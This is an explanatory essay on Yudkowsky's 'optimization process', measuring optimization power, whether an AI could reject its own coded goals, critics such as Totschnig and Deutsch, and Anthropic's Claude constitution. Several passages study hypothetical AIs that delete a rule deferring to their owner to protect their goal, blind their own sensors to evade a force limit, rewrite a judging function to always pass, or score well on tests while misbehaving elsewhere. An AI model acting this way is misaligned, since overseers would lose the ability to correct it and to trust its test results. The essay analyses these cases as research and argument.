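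Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he changed his mind while writing science fiction. His unfinished story involved a physical effect that made a chosen outcome happen without any thought or evolution. Whatever had to happen to produce that outcome would happen too, so an effect that guaranteed an unbroken vase might cause a falling vase to land on a cushion. Until then, he had mainly contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The fictional effect gave him a third example, and when he looked for what all three had in common, he decided that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

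Yudkowsky thought that even "goal" was too human a word. People who imagine an agent with a goal imagine it wanting something, and can then easily imagine it asking whether the goal is wise or realising that its programmers meant something else. Few people would expect this of the effect that saves the vase. He says the new idea also showed him that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity by turning everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

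Yudkowsky isn't sure what order these events happened in, but he was using the term "optimization process" in print by May 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He said at the start that he was still calling it an "Artificial Intelligence", though "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He also wrote that such a process "is not a god", and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinion if it did something he disagreed with.

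### Natural selection and AIXI on the map

In 2008, Yudkowsky placed his map of possible minds inside a larger space of optimization processes. The bottom of this space is natural selection in its earliest form, when simple things in some tidal pool copied themselves, sometimes changed and sometimes died.

Yudkowsky also asked whether there could be an optimization process as powerful as human civilization that we wouldn't recognise as a mind. His tentative candidate was Hutter's mathematical agent AIXI, which considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler worlds, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because no computer could finish its calculations.

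In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky called AIXI "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, because it can't recognise itself in a mirror. One argument for this is that AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate. No computer could simulate AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI itself.

The AI researcher Shane Legg asked in the comments for a proof. Yudkowsky pointed to an old mailing-list discussion of AIXI-tl, a limited version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Legg guessed that the limited version had failings of this sort, but considered the claim about AIXI itself only an opinion. Another reader suggested giving AIXI a webcam and a mirror and rewarding it only when it printed "I recognize myself", which he thought it would eventually learn to do every time. Someone else asked what would happen if it accidentally destroyed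 its own brain first. Learning to print a sentence is weak evidence of self-recognition, since a parrot can learn to say "I am a parrot". The exchange didn't settle whether AIXI belongs outside the space of minds.

### Measuring optimization in bits

In 2008, Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure how much optimization a process has done. You rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst by the preferences of the process. You then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. To express this in bits, you take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse the sign:

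optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

For example, a row of ten light switches has 1,024 possible settings. Suppose Anna wants as many lights on as possible and turns on all ten. Only one setting in 1,024 is that good, so she has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If she misses one switch, 11 settings are at least as good as hers (the ten with one light off and the one with every light on), so her score drops to about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so at 20 bits that fraction is about one in a million.

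### What the measure needs from outside

Anna's score depends on what she prefers as well as on the lights. If she wanted the room dark, having all ten lights on is the worst possible result. Every setting is at least as good, so her score is zero.

You also need a baseline, meaning the set of things that could have happened and how likely each was. If nine of the lights were stuck on before Anna arrived, there were only two possible settings, and turning on the tenth light counts as 1 bit of optimization instead of 10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit as a "default distribution", which describes what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) had already objected that it is unclear what "a million random tries" means. Someone could try to produce a good play by randomly shuffling letters,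 words or whole scenes, and success would be far less surprising with scenes.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that we can explain any behaviour as optimizing something unless we limit which preferences a process might have. If you flip a coin 30 times and get a jumble of heads and tails, you could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization.

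Yudkowsky replied that we should attribute preferences to something only if doing so helps us predict what it will do. You can't predict each move of the chess computer Deep Blue, but if you suppose that it wants to win, you can predict that it will beat you. If a coin always lands heads, supposing that it wants to land heads doesn't help you predict anything more. This is a good answer to Hanson, but it means that whether we should attribute preferences to something depends partly on who is observing it. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published in October 2008, Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention preferences.

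In the same post, he argues that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that an optimization process produced it. A commenter pointed out an exception. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. So we need to know both the number of bits and what an optimizer would probably have achieved.

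The measure also leaves out effort. A program that tries every possibility will find the best one and get the highest score, even if it takes a billion years. Yudkowsky therefore suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He considers natural selection stupid by this standard, because it needs far more time and material than human engineers do. He also expects an intelligent system to be good at many kinds of task, so a high score at chess alone would not be enough.

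He didn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He offered the formula as an ideal that other measures could approximate.

### What the term gains and what it assumes

The main advantage of the term "optimization process" is that it lets us discuss what an AI might do without first deciding whether it is conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite chess programs as evidence that a machine can intelligently pursue a result without being conscious. A chess program affects only a chessboard, but it can win whether or not it enjoys winning.

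The term also covers things larger than any single mind. When a reader objected that a car designer relies on what the rest of society has discovered, Yudkowsky said this was one reason he wrote "optimization process" instead of "optimizer". He added that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

The main disadvantage is that the term implies a target. A commenter called Roko objected that some minds may not have one, and that his own mind was not an optimization process of the kind Yudkowsky described. His example was a program that produces A, then B, then A again, forever. If it preferred either one, it should stop there. Legg replied that the program might prefer to alternate. Roko answered that if we allow preferences about whole histories, every possible agent is trivially maximizing something.

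Roko was right that this makes the claim empty, since nothing an agent did could count against it. But we can't rule out preferences about histories, because people have them. Another commenter pointed out that pleasure takes time, so even someone who cares only about pleasure cares about more than the state of the world at one instant. We can more usefully ask whether a fairly simple preference predicts what a system will do next, which brings us back to Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson.

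Yudkowsky didn't think people fit the ideal either. In June 2004, he wrote on a mailing list that "Humans aren't expected utility maximizers", meaning that we don't consistently choose whatever has the best average result by our own standards. He told Roko that not everything in a mind is optimization. His map puts minds inside the space of optimization processes, so it works only if that space includes processes that optimize imperfectly and just some of the time.

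Calling an AI an "optimization process" therefore avoids attributing human feelings to it but keeps the idea that it is aiming at something. The term can also suggest that the AI is aiming at something in the outside world, even though some optimizers don't. An engineer's program may test millions of wing shapes in a simulation and select the one with the least drag. The program is optimizing, but it does nothing to make real aircraft fly better unless somebody builds the wing. To show that an advanced AI would try to change the world, you need an argument about that AI beyond calling it a powerful optimization process.

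### Later definitions

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan showed that if we judge only by results, we can easily count too many things as optimizers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and very few arrangements of the same plastic would do this as well, so by that standard the cap seems to be an optimizer. But it was the cap's designers, not the cap, who searched for ways to keep the water in.

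Hubinger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by defining an optimizer by what happens inside it. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score highly on an objective represented within the system. This definition includes a chess program that compares moves but excludes a bottle cap. They wanted to know when training might produce an AI that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that could differ from the one it was trained on. Their definition is harder to apply than Yudkowsky's because we have to look inside the system, and a neural network may not contain anything we can easily identify as a search or an objective.

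Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, went back to defining optimization by behaviour, but required an optimizing system to move predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A capped bottle of water fails this test because if you take off the cap and tip the bottle over, the water runs out and doesn't come back. Flint doesn't separate the optimizer from what it optimizes. A builder and a half-finished house can form one optimizing system, because the builder rebuilds a wall if a storm knocks it down.

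This definition correctly excludes bottle caps, but it is still very broad. A marble in a bowl qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever you release it and rolls back if you push it. We also have to decide which disturbances count, because the wall won't be repaired if the storm kills the builder.

Researchers have since tried to measure goal-directedness in language models. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea, Bellot and colleagues (2025) asked how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuing a given goal. They tested each model on the separate parts of a task to estimate how well it could do on the whole, then compared that estimate with how well it actually did. A model that can measure blocks accurately but builds a tower without measuring them carefully would get a low score. Most of the models fell short of what their abilities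 allowed, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

This method avoids Hanson's problem because the researchers choose the goal instead of inferring it from behaviour. But for the same reason, they can't use it to find out whether a model has goals that nobody gave it.

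## Could a programmed AI reject its own code?

A newly written program has no earlier mind that could compare its code with what it already wants. Many people still expect that an AI with bad goals would read its own code, see that the goals were unreasonable and reject the code. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that this expectation comes from thinking of programming as giving orders to a servant, who has a mind before the orders arrive and can compare them with what he already wants.

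He called this imaginary earlier mind a ghost in the machine. The phrase comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to mock Descartes's view that the mind is a non-physical thing inside the body. Ryle compared Descartes to a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those places are organised, not another building. Similarly, Ryle thought that a mind is not a separate thing behind a person's intelligent behaviour.

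Yudkowsky's June 2008 post *Ghosts in the Machine* uses the phrase for a different mistake from the one Ryle used it for, and doesn't mention Ryle. The mistake is to imagine that an AI contains a core of good sense, separate from its code, that can overrule the code. Someone could reject Descartes's view of people and still make this mistake about AI.

One of his examples is a student whose program printed a shopping bill before calculating it, so every total came out as zero. The student thought the right answer was logical, so the computer should have put the instructions in the right order. A reader commented that some programming languages do let you write the steps in any order. That is true, but those languages do what the student expected only because somebody wrote software that works out the order.

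### What happens when a program reviews itself

People often told Yudkowsky that an AI able to edit its own code would delete any friendly goals its programmers had given it. He asked where that decision would come from.

An AI that checks whether its goals are any good needs a procedure for checking them, and that procedure needs a standard, such as "reject any goal that would cause suffering". The procedure is more code, and its standard comes from the same design as the goals. You could add a second procedure to check the first, but the second would need a standard too. So an AI can reject one of its goals only if something else in the AI counts against that goal.

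An imaginary AI looks after a flower bed with room for 100 tulips or 150 daffodils. Its only goal is to grow as many tulips as possible. It can change this goal, but it first judges any change by the goal it has now. It predicts that it will plant 100 tulips if it keeps the goal and none if it starts wanting daffodils instead. It therefore keeps the goal, however much it knows about daffodils. In his 2006 draft on AI risk, Yudkowsky compared this to refusing a pill that would make him enjoy murder. He would refuse it because he currently prefers that people don't die.

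The result depends on the reviewing rule, as the table shows.

| Reviewing rule | Score for keeping tulips | Score for switching to daffodils | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count tulips | 100 | 0 | Keeps tulips |
| Count whatever the AI would want after the change | 100 | 150 | Switches |
| Count the flowers the owner probably wants | 30 | 105 | Switches |
| Obey the owner, who asks for daffodils | none | none | Switches |

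Under the second rule, the AI prefers whichever goal it could achieve most fully. A reader of Yudkowsky's post described the extreme case, in which an AI ignores the world and rewrites its judging function to always return "true".

Under the third rule, the AI wants the owner to have the flowers she likes, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants tulips and a 70% chance that she wants daffodils. The expected number of flowers she wants is 0.3 × 100 = 30 if it plants tulips and 0.7 × 150 = 105 if it plants daffodils. It would stay with tulips only if it thought there was more than a 60% chance that she wanted them. When it switches to daffodils, its final goal is still to please the owner. Tulips were only a means, like green paint for the AI that wanted to give car buyers what they wanted.

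The fourth rule, deference to a person, works only if the AI can't use its tulip goal to judge the rule. If it can, it deletes the rule, because keeping the rule might leave it with no tulips, while deleting the rule would guarantee 100. A designer who wants an AI to defer has to make deference part of the standard by which the AI judges changes to itself.

### A bootstrap, not a skyhook

An AI could hand back its own code if somebody had built it to do so. Yudkowsky didn't think self-review was impossible, and in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he mentions the idea of designing a friendly AI to review its own code and possibly return it to the programmers.

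He called this kind of review "a bootstrap, not a skyhook." A computer bootstraps when it is switched on and a small program already stored in it loads a larger one. A skyhook is an imaginary hook that hangs from the sky and lifts things without any support. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word for explanations that rely on a miracle at the crucial point. An AI that improves its own values is bootstrapping, because it uses the abilities and standards it already has.

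People who revise their morality by its own standards can preserve its mistakes. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes people revising their morality until it is perfectly consistent and they no longer want to change it. Because they judge each revision by the morality they are revising, an error at the start can make them stop too early, at a bad result. Similarly, a proofreader who thinks "seperate" is the correct spelling can read a page ten times without correcting it.

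Yudkowsky is right that nothing outside an AI's design and history reviews its code. But it doesn't follow that the AI's goals will never change, or that they will be the ones its programmers intended. *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?* (2015) reports that many people drew a similar conclusion, citing Yudkowsky's post against the idea that a friendly AI could have goals contrary to its programming.

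Even the AI that counts only tulips would change its goal under some conditions. If a neighbour reliably promised to plant 500 tulips in return for the AI starting to want daffodils, switching would score 500 and refusing would score 100. A programming error could also change the goal without any review.

An AI can also defeat its programmers' purpose without changing its goal. One reader of *Ghosts in the Machine* imagined a robot programmed not to use much force when it sees a human. The robot follows this code exactly, but it adjusts its vision so that it doesn't see the human, and then pushes as hard as it likes. Yudkowsky had warned that a program won't necessarily do what its programmers want.

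### Could a better understanding of the world change an AI's goals?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks that an AI with a general understanding of the world could revise its final goals. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he disputes what he calls the finality argument, the argument that a rational agent will never change its final goal because it judges every action by that goal, and changing the goal would make it harder to achieve. Totschnig objects that the argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its beliefs about the world.

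Totschnig first argues that an AI's beliefs affect what its goal means. Suppose an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clips. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, he asks whether the objects it goes on making are still paper clips. Defining the goal in exact scientific terms may not help, because scientific theories can be wrong. An AI told to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what to do when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

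This is a good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to change as it learns, even if the wording of its goal stays the same. But the AI still needs some way to choose between interpretations. It might follow the words literally or ask what the people who wrote them would have wanted if they had known more. Its method comes from its design or from what it has learned since.

Totschnig's second, more ambitious argument is that a general AI would understand that goals get their authority from values, and so would drop a goal that served no value it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from an agent's own will. Totschnig expects the AI to change its original goal whichever view is right.

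In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis summarises Totschnig's view as the claim that the AI's values would control how it changed its goals. If those values came from its design, the AI starts with the values it was given, and a badly designed AI may start with bad ones. If the AI is supposed to discover its values, Totschnig needs to explain why discovering them would change what it does, since a historian can understand exactly why an insult obliged a gentleman to fight a duel without feeling any obligation to fight one.

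Totschnig begins by claiming only that an AI could revise its final goal, but later says we can be sure that a general AI won't pursue just any goal we give it. His arguments support the first claim much better than the second. The Ethics Blog (2022) makes the related objection that Totschnig criticises other writers for imagining future AI as a more powerful version of today's specialised machines, but seems to imagine it as a self-critical human being.

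If Totschnig is right, we needn't fear an AI that turns everything into paper clips. But he thinks we would also have to give up hope of a highly intelligent AI that remains under our control.

### Could a general reasoner criticise all its own values?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further than Totschnig. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from making guesses and criticising them. He thinks that any artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI that can create new explanations, would have to think this way too. Its goals would also be open to criticism, since "Objectives are ideas like any others".

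A chess program can't decide halfway through a game that it would rather make an interesting move than a winning one. Deutsch says an AGI could, and that it could also invent a new game or refuse to play. He concludes that creating an AGI would be more like raising a child than ordinary programming. He thinks forcing it to keep a fixed goal would be wrong and would also make it worse at solving unexpected problems.

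In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, Eli Tyre replies to the self-described critical rationalists who hold this view. He agrees that an AGI's goals would be ideas and would change over time. He also says that making AI safe doesn't mean locking in our present values. But he argues that we always criticise a goal by appealing to other goals. A medical student might give up medicine after learning that another career would save more lives. The student wouldn't give it up to paint things orange because that would make the world more orange, unless the student already cared about that.

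An AGI that cared only about paper clips could consider every other goal, but it would judge each one by how many paper clips would result. Tyre adds that Deutsch's followers can't easily call this AGI impossible, because they believe that a general-purpose computer can run any program. Deutsch might answer that such a narrow mind wouldn't be creative enough to count as an AGI. His main evidence is that prehistoric societies, which he believes forced everyone to conform, produced almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. But those societies suppressed other interests that people had, and a mind that had never wanted anything except paper clips would have none to suppress.

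Tyre also argues that many goals are stable because people who have them want to keep them. He says people with a high sex drive would refuse a pill to remove it, and asexual people would refuse one to give them a sex drive. This is plausible, but his evidence is informal. He relies on reactions at workshops he ran, and the worksheet asked about a button that would make everyone in the world asexual or bisexual, which is a different question.

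You can sometimes criticize a goal without appealing to a rival one, because the goal rests on a false belief. If your greatest wish is to please Zeus and you learn that Zeus doesn't exist, you can't carry on as before. What you do next will depend on what else you care about.

Deutsch's view is more convincing for minds with many values, because they can use some of their values to criticise the others. After enough rounds of criticism, such a mind might have none of its original values left, just as a crew could replace every plank of a ship while staying afloat. Tyre isn't sure whether any agent would abandon all the goals it started with, but the case against a ghost in the machine doesn't rule it out. Even so, two minds that start with different values and different standards for judging them may end up with very different values.

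### When nobody wrote the values as code

In 2008, Yudkowsky was discussing AIs whose programmers build the decision-making themselves. The developers of today's language models instead write a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network produces the kind of text they want. Any values the model acquires depend on those weights, and nobody can find those values written in a line of code.

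The argument against a ghost in the machine also applies to trained models. If a model questions one of its values, the same network that holds the value does the questioning. But developers also instruct models in ordinary language, and a model can refuse those instructions. Yudkowsky mentions students who put comments in their programs telling the computer what they wanted, which had no effect because computers skip comments. A language model does respond to such explanations, because it was trained to. How it responds depends on its weights, so it can refuse without any ghost overruling its code.

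The gardening example fits these models less well. A network may have no single rule for scoring changes to its goals, and developers can change its values through further training without its approval.

### What can giving a model reasons do?

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) is addressed mainly to Claude and explains why Anthropic wants it to behave in certain ways.

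Unless Claude contains a ghost that these reasons might persuade directly, they can only appeal to something that training has already put into the model, or help to change the model through more training. Anthropic relies on both. It expects Claude to reason with human concepts because Claude learned from human writing. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude also uses the constitution to write training examples and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on the results, so the reasons help to form the standards that later models will use to judge them.

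Reasons can also affect how a model behaves in situations that its training examples don't cover. In an experiment it calls a toy demonstration, Anthropic trained models on the same examples of cheese preferences but gave them different explanations of the values behind those preferences. When tested on other subjects, such as art and transport, each model tended to follow the values it had been given. Similarly, two people who buy the same cheese, one because it is cheap and the other because it is local, may well choose different furniture.

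Anthropic found a similar pattern in tests of whether models misbehave when they act on their own using software tools. *Teaching Claude why* concludes that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. A longer account by Anthropic says that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was among the methods that worked best. It also describes another method that improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, so a model can do well on a test while remaining just as likely to misbehave elsewhere.

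Giving a model reasons doesn't guarantee that it will act on them. The AI that counts only tulips could repeat a good case for daffodils and still score them zero. A language model might likewise learn to recite its developers' reasons without being guided by them, as a pupil can write a good essay against cheating and still cheat. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

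We can also learn little from a model's approval of its own constitution. Anthropic showed the full text to four Claude models and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it. According to *Claude's Constitution*, an outside summary of the company's report, Claude Mythos Preview said yes in the first sentence of all 25 answers. But Anthropic uses the constitution to train its models, and a model trained in the same way on a worse constitution might have approved of that one just as readily.

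## Why would no argument persuade every possible mind?

Yudkowsky denied that any AI contains a ghost that could overrule its code. If every AI had one, a good enough argument might persuade the ghost and so persuade any AI. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he gave two reasons to think that every argument fails to persuade some possible mind. The first relies on the number of possible minds, and the second, which is much stronger, relies on how easily somebody could alter a mind.

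### The argument from numbers

The day before, Yudkowsky had argued that a claim about all minds has a vast number of chances to be false. "Every mind accepts this argument" is such a claim, so it seems very likely to be false. He was cautious about this conclusion, writing only that his earlier point "would seem to argue" for it.

He was right to be cautious, because a claim with a trillion chances to be false can still be true. One reader gave the example that every whole number from one to a trillion is positive.

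In 2013, another reader raised a more detailed objection on LessWrong. The reader at first thought the argument refuted itself, because its premise, that any claim about all minds is probably false, looked like a claim about all minds. Others replied that the premise is about claims, just as "most books about whales are long" is about books. One of them suggested a clearer wording: for most properties, not every mind has them.

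The reader accepted this and made a better objection. Most prime numbers are odd, but it doesn't follow that the prime number 2 is odd. Similarly, most claims about all minds could be false even if a particular argument persuaded all of them.

The person who suggested the new wording replied that the premise still gives us a starting probability. There are 25 primes below 100, and 24 of them are odd. If you know only that somebody picked one at random, you should be 96% confident it is odd, but the 96% stops mattering once you learn the number is 2. On this reading, the size of mind design space is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have a universally compelling argument, but it doesn't refute someone who can explain why their argument is an exception.

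Someone else tried to defend a stronger conclusion by giving each mind a 50% chance of accepting an argument and multiplying these chances together. This calculation assumes that people who believe in a universally compelling argument are wrong, since they think every mind has a 100% chance of accepting it.

### The little grey man

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that all thinking happens in some physical system. He argues that if one system responds to an argument by agreeing, somebody could build another that responds by disagreeing. This argument from alteration would work even if there were only a few possible minds.

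Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind agrees with a persuasive argument. We could build a nearly identical mind with a tiny trapdoor under that transistor. At that moment, a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts, which means disagreement. For the argument to persuade every mind, a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the system, would have to appear from nowhere and strangle the grey man.

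One reader asked how the two figures differed, and what would happen if something did make the blue woman appear every time. We could build a mind with a blue woman in it, but we could also build one without her. For an argument to be universally compelling, she would have to be in every mind, while Yudkowsky's claim requires the grey man to be in only one.

Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. Similarly, chocolate poisons dogs much more easily than people because dogs break it down more slowly. Strictly speaking, the food and the argument matter too, since carrots don't poison dogs and a mind that accepts one argument may reject another. But Yudkowsky's point still holds, because you can't tell whether an argument will persuade a mind by examining only the argument.

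### The same argument in symbols

We can describe a mind's behaviour with a function f, which takes everything the mind has experienced so far and gives its response. Let E be a history of experiences that ends with the mind hearing some argument, and suppose that f(E) = assent. We can now define a second mind, g:

g(h) = dissent, if h is E

g(h) = f(h), for every other history h

If a computer can run f, it can also run g. A programmer can add a step to the program for f that compares the mind's history with a stored copy of E. Because E is finite, this comparison always finishes. If the two match, the program outputs "dissent", and otherwise it does what f would have done. This works whether the argument at the end of E is a proof in geometry, a plea for mercy, or anything else.

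This g dissents only when its history is exactly E. If it heard the same argument a minute later, its history would be different and it would agree. But we can make g dissent in as many situations as we like, such as whenever its history includes a certain text. Yudkowsky allows for this by describing systems that behave differently "at a set of points". Writing a program that recognised every possible paraphrase of the text would be harder.

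A more serious problem is that g may have been persuaded after all. If you put your hand over someone's mouth, you stop them from saying they agree, but they still agree. One reader imagined a copy of himself running on a computer, attached to a device that reset the copy whenever anybody asked whether the sky was blue. He would call the copy a mind, but he wouldn't count the device as part of it.

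This complaint about the trapdoor is fair, but a mind can also reject an argument through its ordinary way of thinking, without any extra device. In Yudkowsky's example, two minds see the same evidence but draw different conclusions because they started with different assumptions.

### A different dissenter for each argument

For each argument, the construction produces a possible mind that rejects it, which is all Yudkowsky claimed. It doesn't produce a single mind that rejects every argument. Similarly, everyone in a village might have a neighbour who dislikes them even if nobody dislikes the whole village. Apart from its response to E, g could be as open to persuasion as a very reasonable person.

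The claim that some mind rejects every argument is easy to prove if almost anything counts as a mind. Someone in the 2013 discussion described a program that prints the number 3 whatever you tell it. The reader who started the discussion doubted that anything unable to process arguments should count as a mind. Yudkowsky's weaker claim avoids this dispute, because g can process arguments nearly as well as f.

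A reader called Prase made a similar point in 2008. He thought that people who could create an AI that considers murder wrong could also create one that is no less intelligent and considers murder acceptable. Roko disagreed, arguing that an AI that murdered people at random would be less successful because it would lose the benefit of having them around. This would give an AI a reason to spare people only for as long as it needed them.

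Even if no single argument would persuade everyone in an audience, there may still be some argument that would persuade each person. Similarly, a restaurant may have no dish that all its customers like and still have something for each of them. So a speaker who knew the audience well might persuade them all of the same conclusion by using different arguments for different people.

### Which groups of minds does the proof cover?

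The proof works for a group of minds if, whenever the group contains f, it also contains g. Mathematicians call such a group "closed" under the change from f to g. For example, the even numbers are closed under adding 2, because the result is always even, but not under adding 1.

| Group | If f is in the group, is g? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All physical systems | Yes | Somebody could build the altered system |
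| All minds a computer could run | Yes | The program needs only one more step |
| Minds that fit in a trillion bits | Usually | The new step and the copy of E take up space |
| Neurologically intact humans | Perhaps not | The alteration might not leave a normal human brain |
| Ideally rational agents | Disputed | Reason might require agreement with the argument |

Yudkowsky's trillion-bit limit on the size of a mind makes little practical difference. A mind that already used every bit might have no room for the change that would make it reject an argument, but he needs only one mind with bits to spare. The human case matters more, and he accepts that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human.

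The disagreement about rational agents is the most important. Suppose a calculator adds correctly except that it gives 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. Someone could build it, but it wouldn't be one of the calculators that always add correctly, because those all answer 4. Similarly, if every rational mind had to accept some argument, a mind that rejected it could still exist, but it wouldn't be rational.

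Several readers thought that believers in universal arguments had always meant only that such arguments would persuade every rational mind. One asked who had ever denied that irrational minds were possible. Yudkowsky's construction doesn't refute this narrower claim, but anyone who makes it still has to explain why reason requires agreement.

You can also narrow the group by considering only minds that could cope with the real world. Phil Goetz suggested that if sufficiently intelligent AIs had to compete for resources, they might differ from one another less than humans do. He offered no measurements. Competition also wouldn't necessarily eliminate g, which performs exactly as well as f except when its history is E.

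A later reader, writing after advances in machine learning, argued that an AI needs an accurate model of the world to perform a wide range of tasks. Such an AI will therefore tend to believe that the sky is blue if it has plenty of evidence. This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to agree about many ordinary facts, but the reader didn't expect accurate models to make them share human values.

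### What a single dissenter doesn't prove

An argument can be valid even if some mind rejects it, because validity only requires that the conclusion be true whenever the premises are. For example, if all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air. We could build a mind that disagreed, but the conclusion would still follow from the premises. If one possible dissenter could make an argument invalid, no argument would be valid, including Yudkowsky's own.

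An argument's conclusion can be true even if a mind rejects the argument. Similarly, rigging a thermometer to show zero whenever the temperature is exactly 20 degrees doesn't make the room any colder.

The construction also doesn't show how many minds reject an argument. It pairs each mind that agrees with one that disagrees, but this doesn't mean that about half of all possible minds reject any given argument. You could also pair every calculator that gets 2 + 2 right with one that gets it wrong, and this wouldn't show how many calculators in shops get it wrong.

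Yudkowsky held that objectivity doesn't depend on convincing every mind. If he was right, some people are wrong to conclude that morality is arbitrary just because no moral argument can persuade everyone. In the following weeks, he set out his own account of what moral words mean.

### What Yudkowsky means by "right"

In *The Meaning of Right* (29 July 2008), Yudkowsky starts with a simple machine that plans how to save a child from a train. The machine works backwards from outcomes in which the child lives and labels everything that leads to them. Flipping a switch would stop the train, so the machine labels that action. If pulling a string flips the switch and pressing a button pulls the string, it labels those actions too.

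He thinks "right" works in people much as this label works in the machine, except that it stands for a far more complicated standard. The human standard includes survival, happiness, justice and people's control over their own lives. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. We use this standard all the time, but he thinks nobody could write it down, just as nobody could list all the neurons in their own brain.

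The standard is fixed, so it doesn't change with the person who is applying it. Yudkowsky explains this with the word "sexy". You could treat it as needing two inputs, the person who is attracted and the person they are looking at. Or you could choose one particular person's taste and apply it to everybody, in which case you need only one input. He uses "right" in this second way:

right(situation), instead of right(person, situation)

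Yudkowsky says that if someone gave him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong. He would want to do it, but by "right" he means the standard he has now, which the pill wouldn't change. In another example, three people find a pie and one insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky says fairness still means a third each, even if the greedy person never agrees.

He therefore thinks moral judgements can be true or false even though they depend on a standard in our minds. Suppose your brain automatically showed you how many objects would be left over if you divided a group into fives. A group of 17 would look different from a group of 18. The objects themselves would not be labelled "2", but it would be true that 17 leaves 2 and false that it leaves 3.

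On this view, an AI that wants only paper clips could know that murder is wrong and commit it anyway. Yudkowsky says a moral argument would not move such an AI.

You could object that the AI might have its own word for whatever leads to more paper clips, and that nothing outside both standards shows ours to be better. Yudkowsky admits he can't offer a source of morality outside humanity, but asks what good one would do. If a great light in the sky told us to kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey. This is a good answer to people who want orders from outside humanity, but it is less helpful to those who worry that our own standard may be badly wrong, since he thinks we can examine each part of it only by using the rest.

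Yudkowsky's account also makes disagreement between people harder to explain. If your standard differs from mine, we may mean different things by "right" and not actually be disagreeing. He hopes this is rare, because people share so much mental machinery. He suggests that two people who disagree are often both trying to work out what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He admits that their answers might still differ.

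### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky illustrated this view with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, which he published on 10 August 2008. It describes a species whose greatest passion is making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that they approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles.

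The Pebblesorters' leader Biko once declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him (91 is 7 times 13, so it isn't prime). Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1,957 were correct. A philosopher ended it by placing a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which persuaded both sides because 103 times 19 is 1,957. This argument works on every Pebblesorter who understands it, but only because they already care about primes, whereas you can understand it and probably feel no urge to scatter a heap of 1,957 pebbles.

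The Pebblesorters are about to build an AI. A few of them, the Heap Relativists, warn that it might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Most find this absurd, and are sure that even an AI that Biko had built to make heaps of 91 would see its mistake and rewrite its goal. Their evidence is that richer and better educated societies have agreed on larger and larger heaps, and that fish, which are much less intelligent, make no heaps at all. But the only intelligent creatures they have observed are Pebblesorters, so they have never seen intelligence without a passion for heaps.

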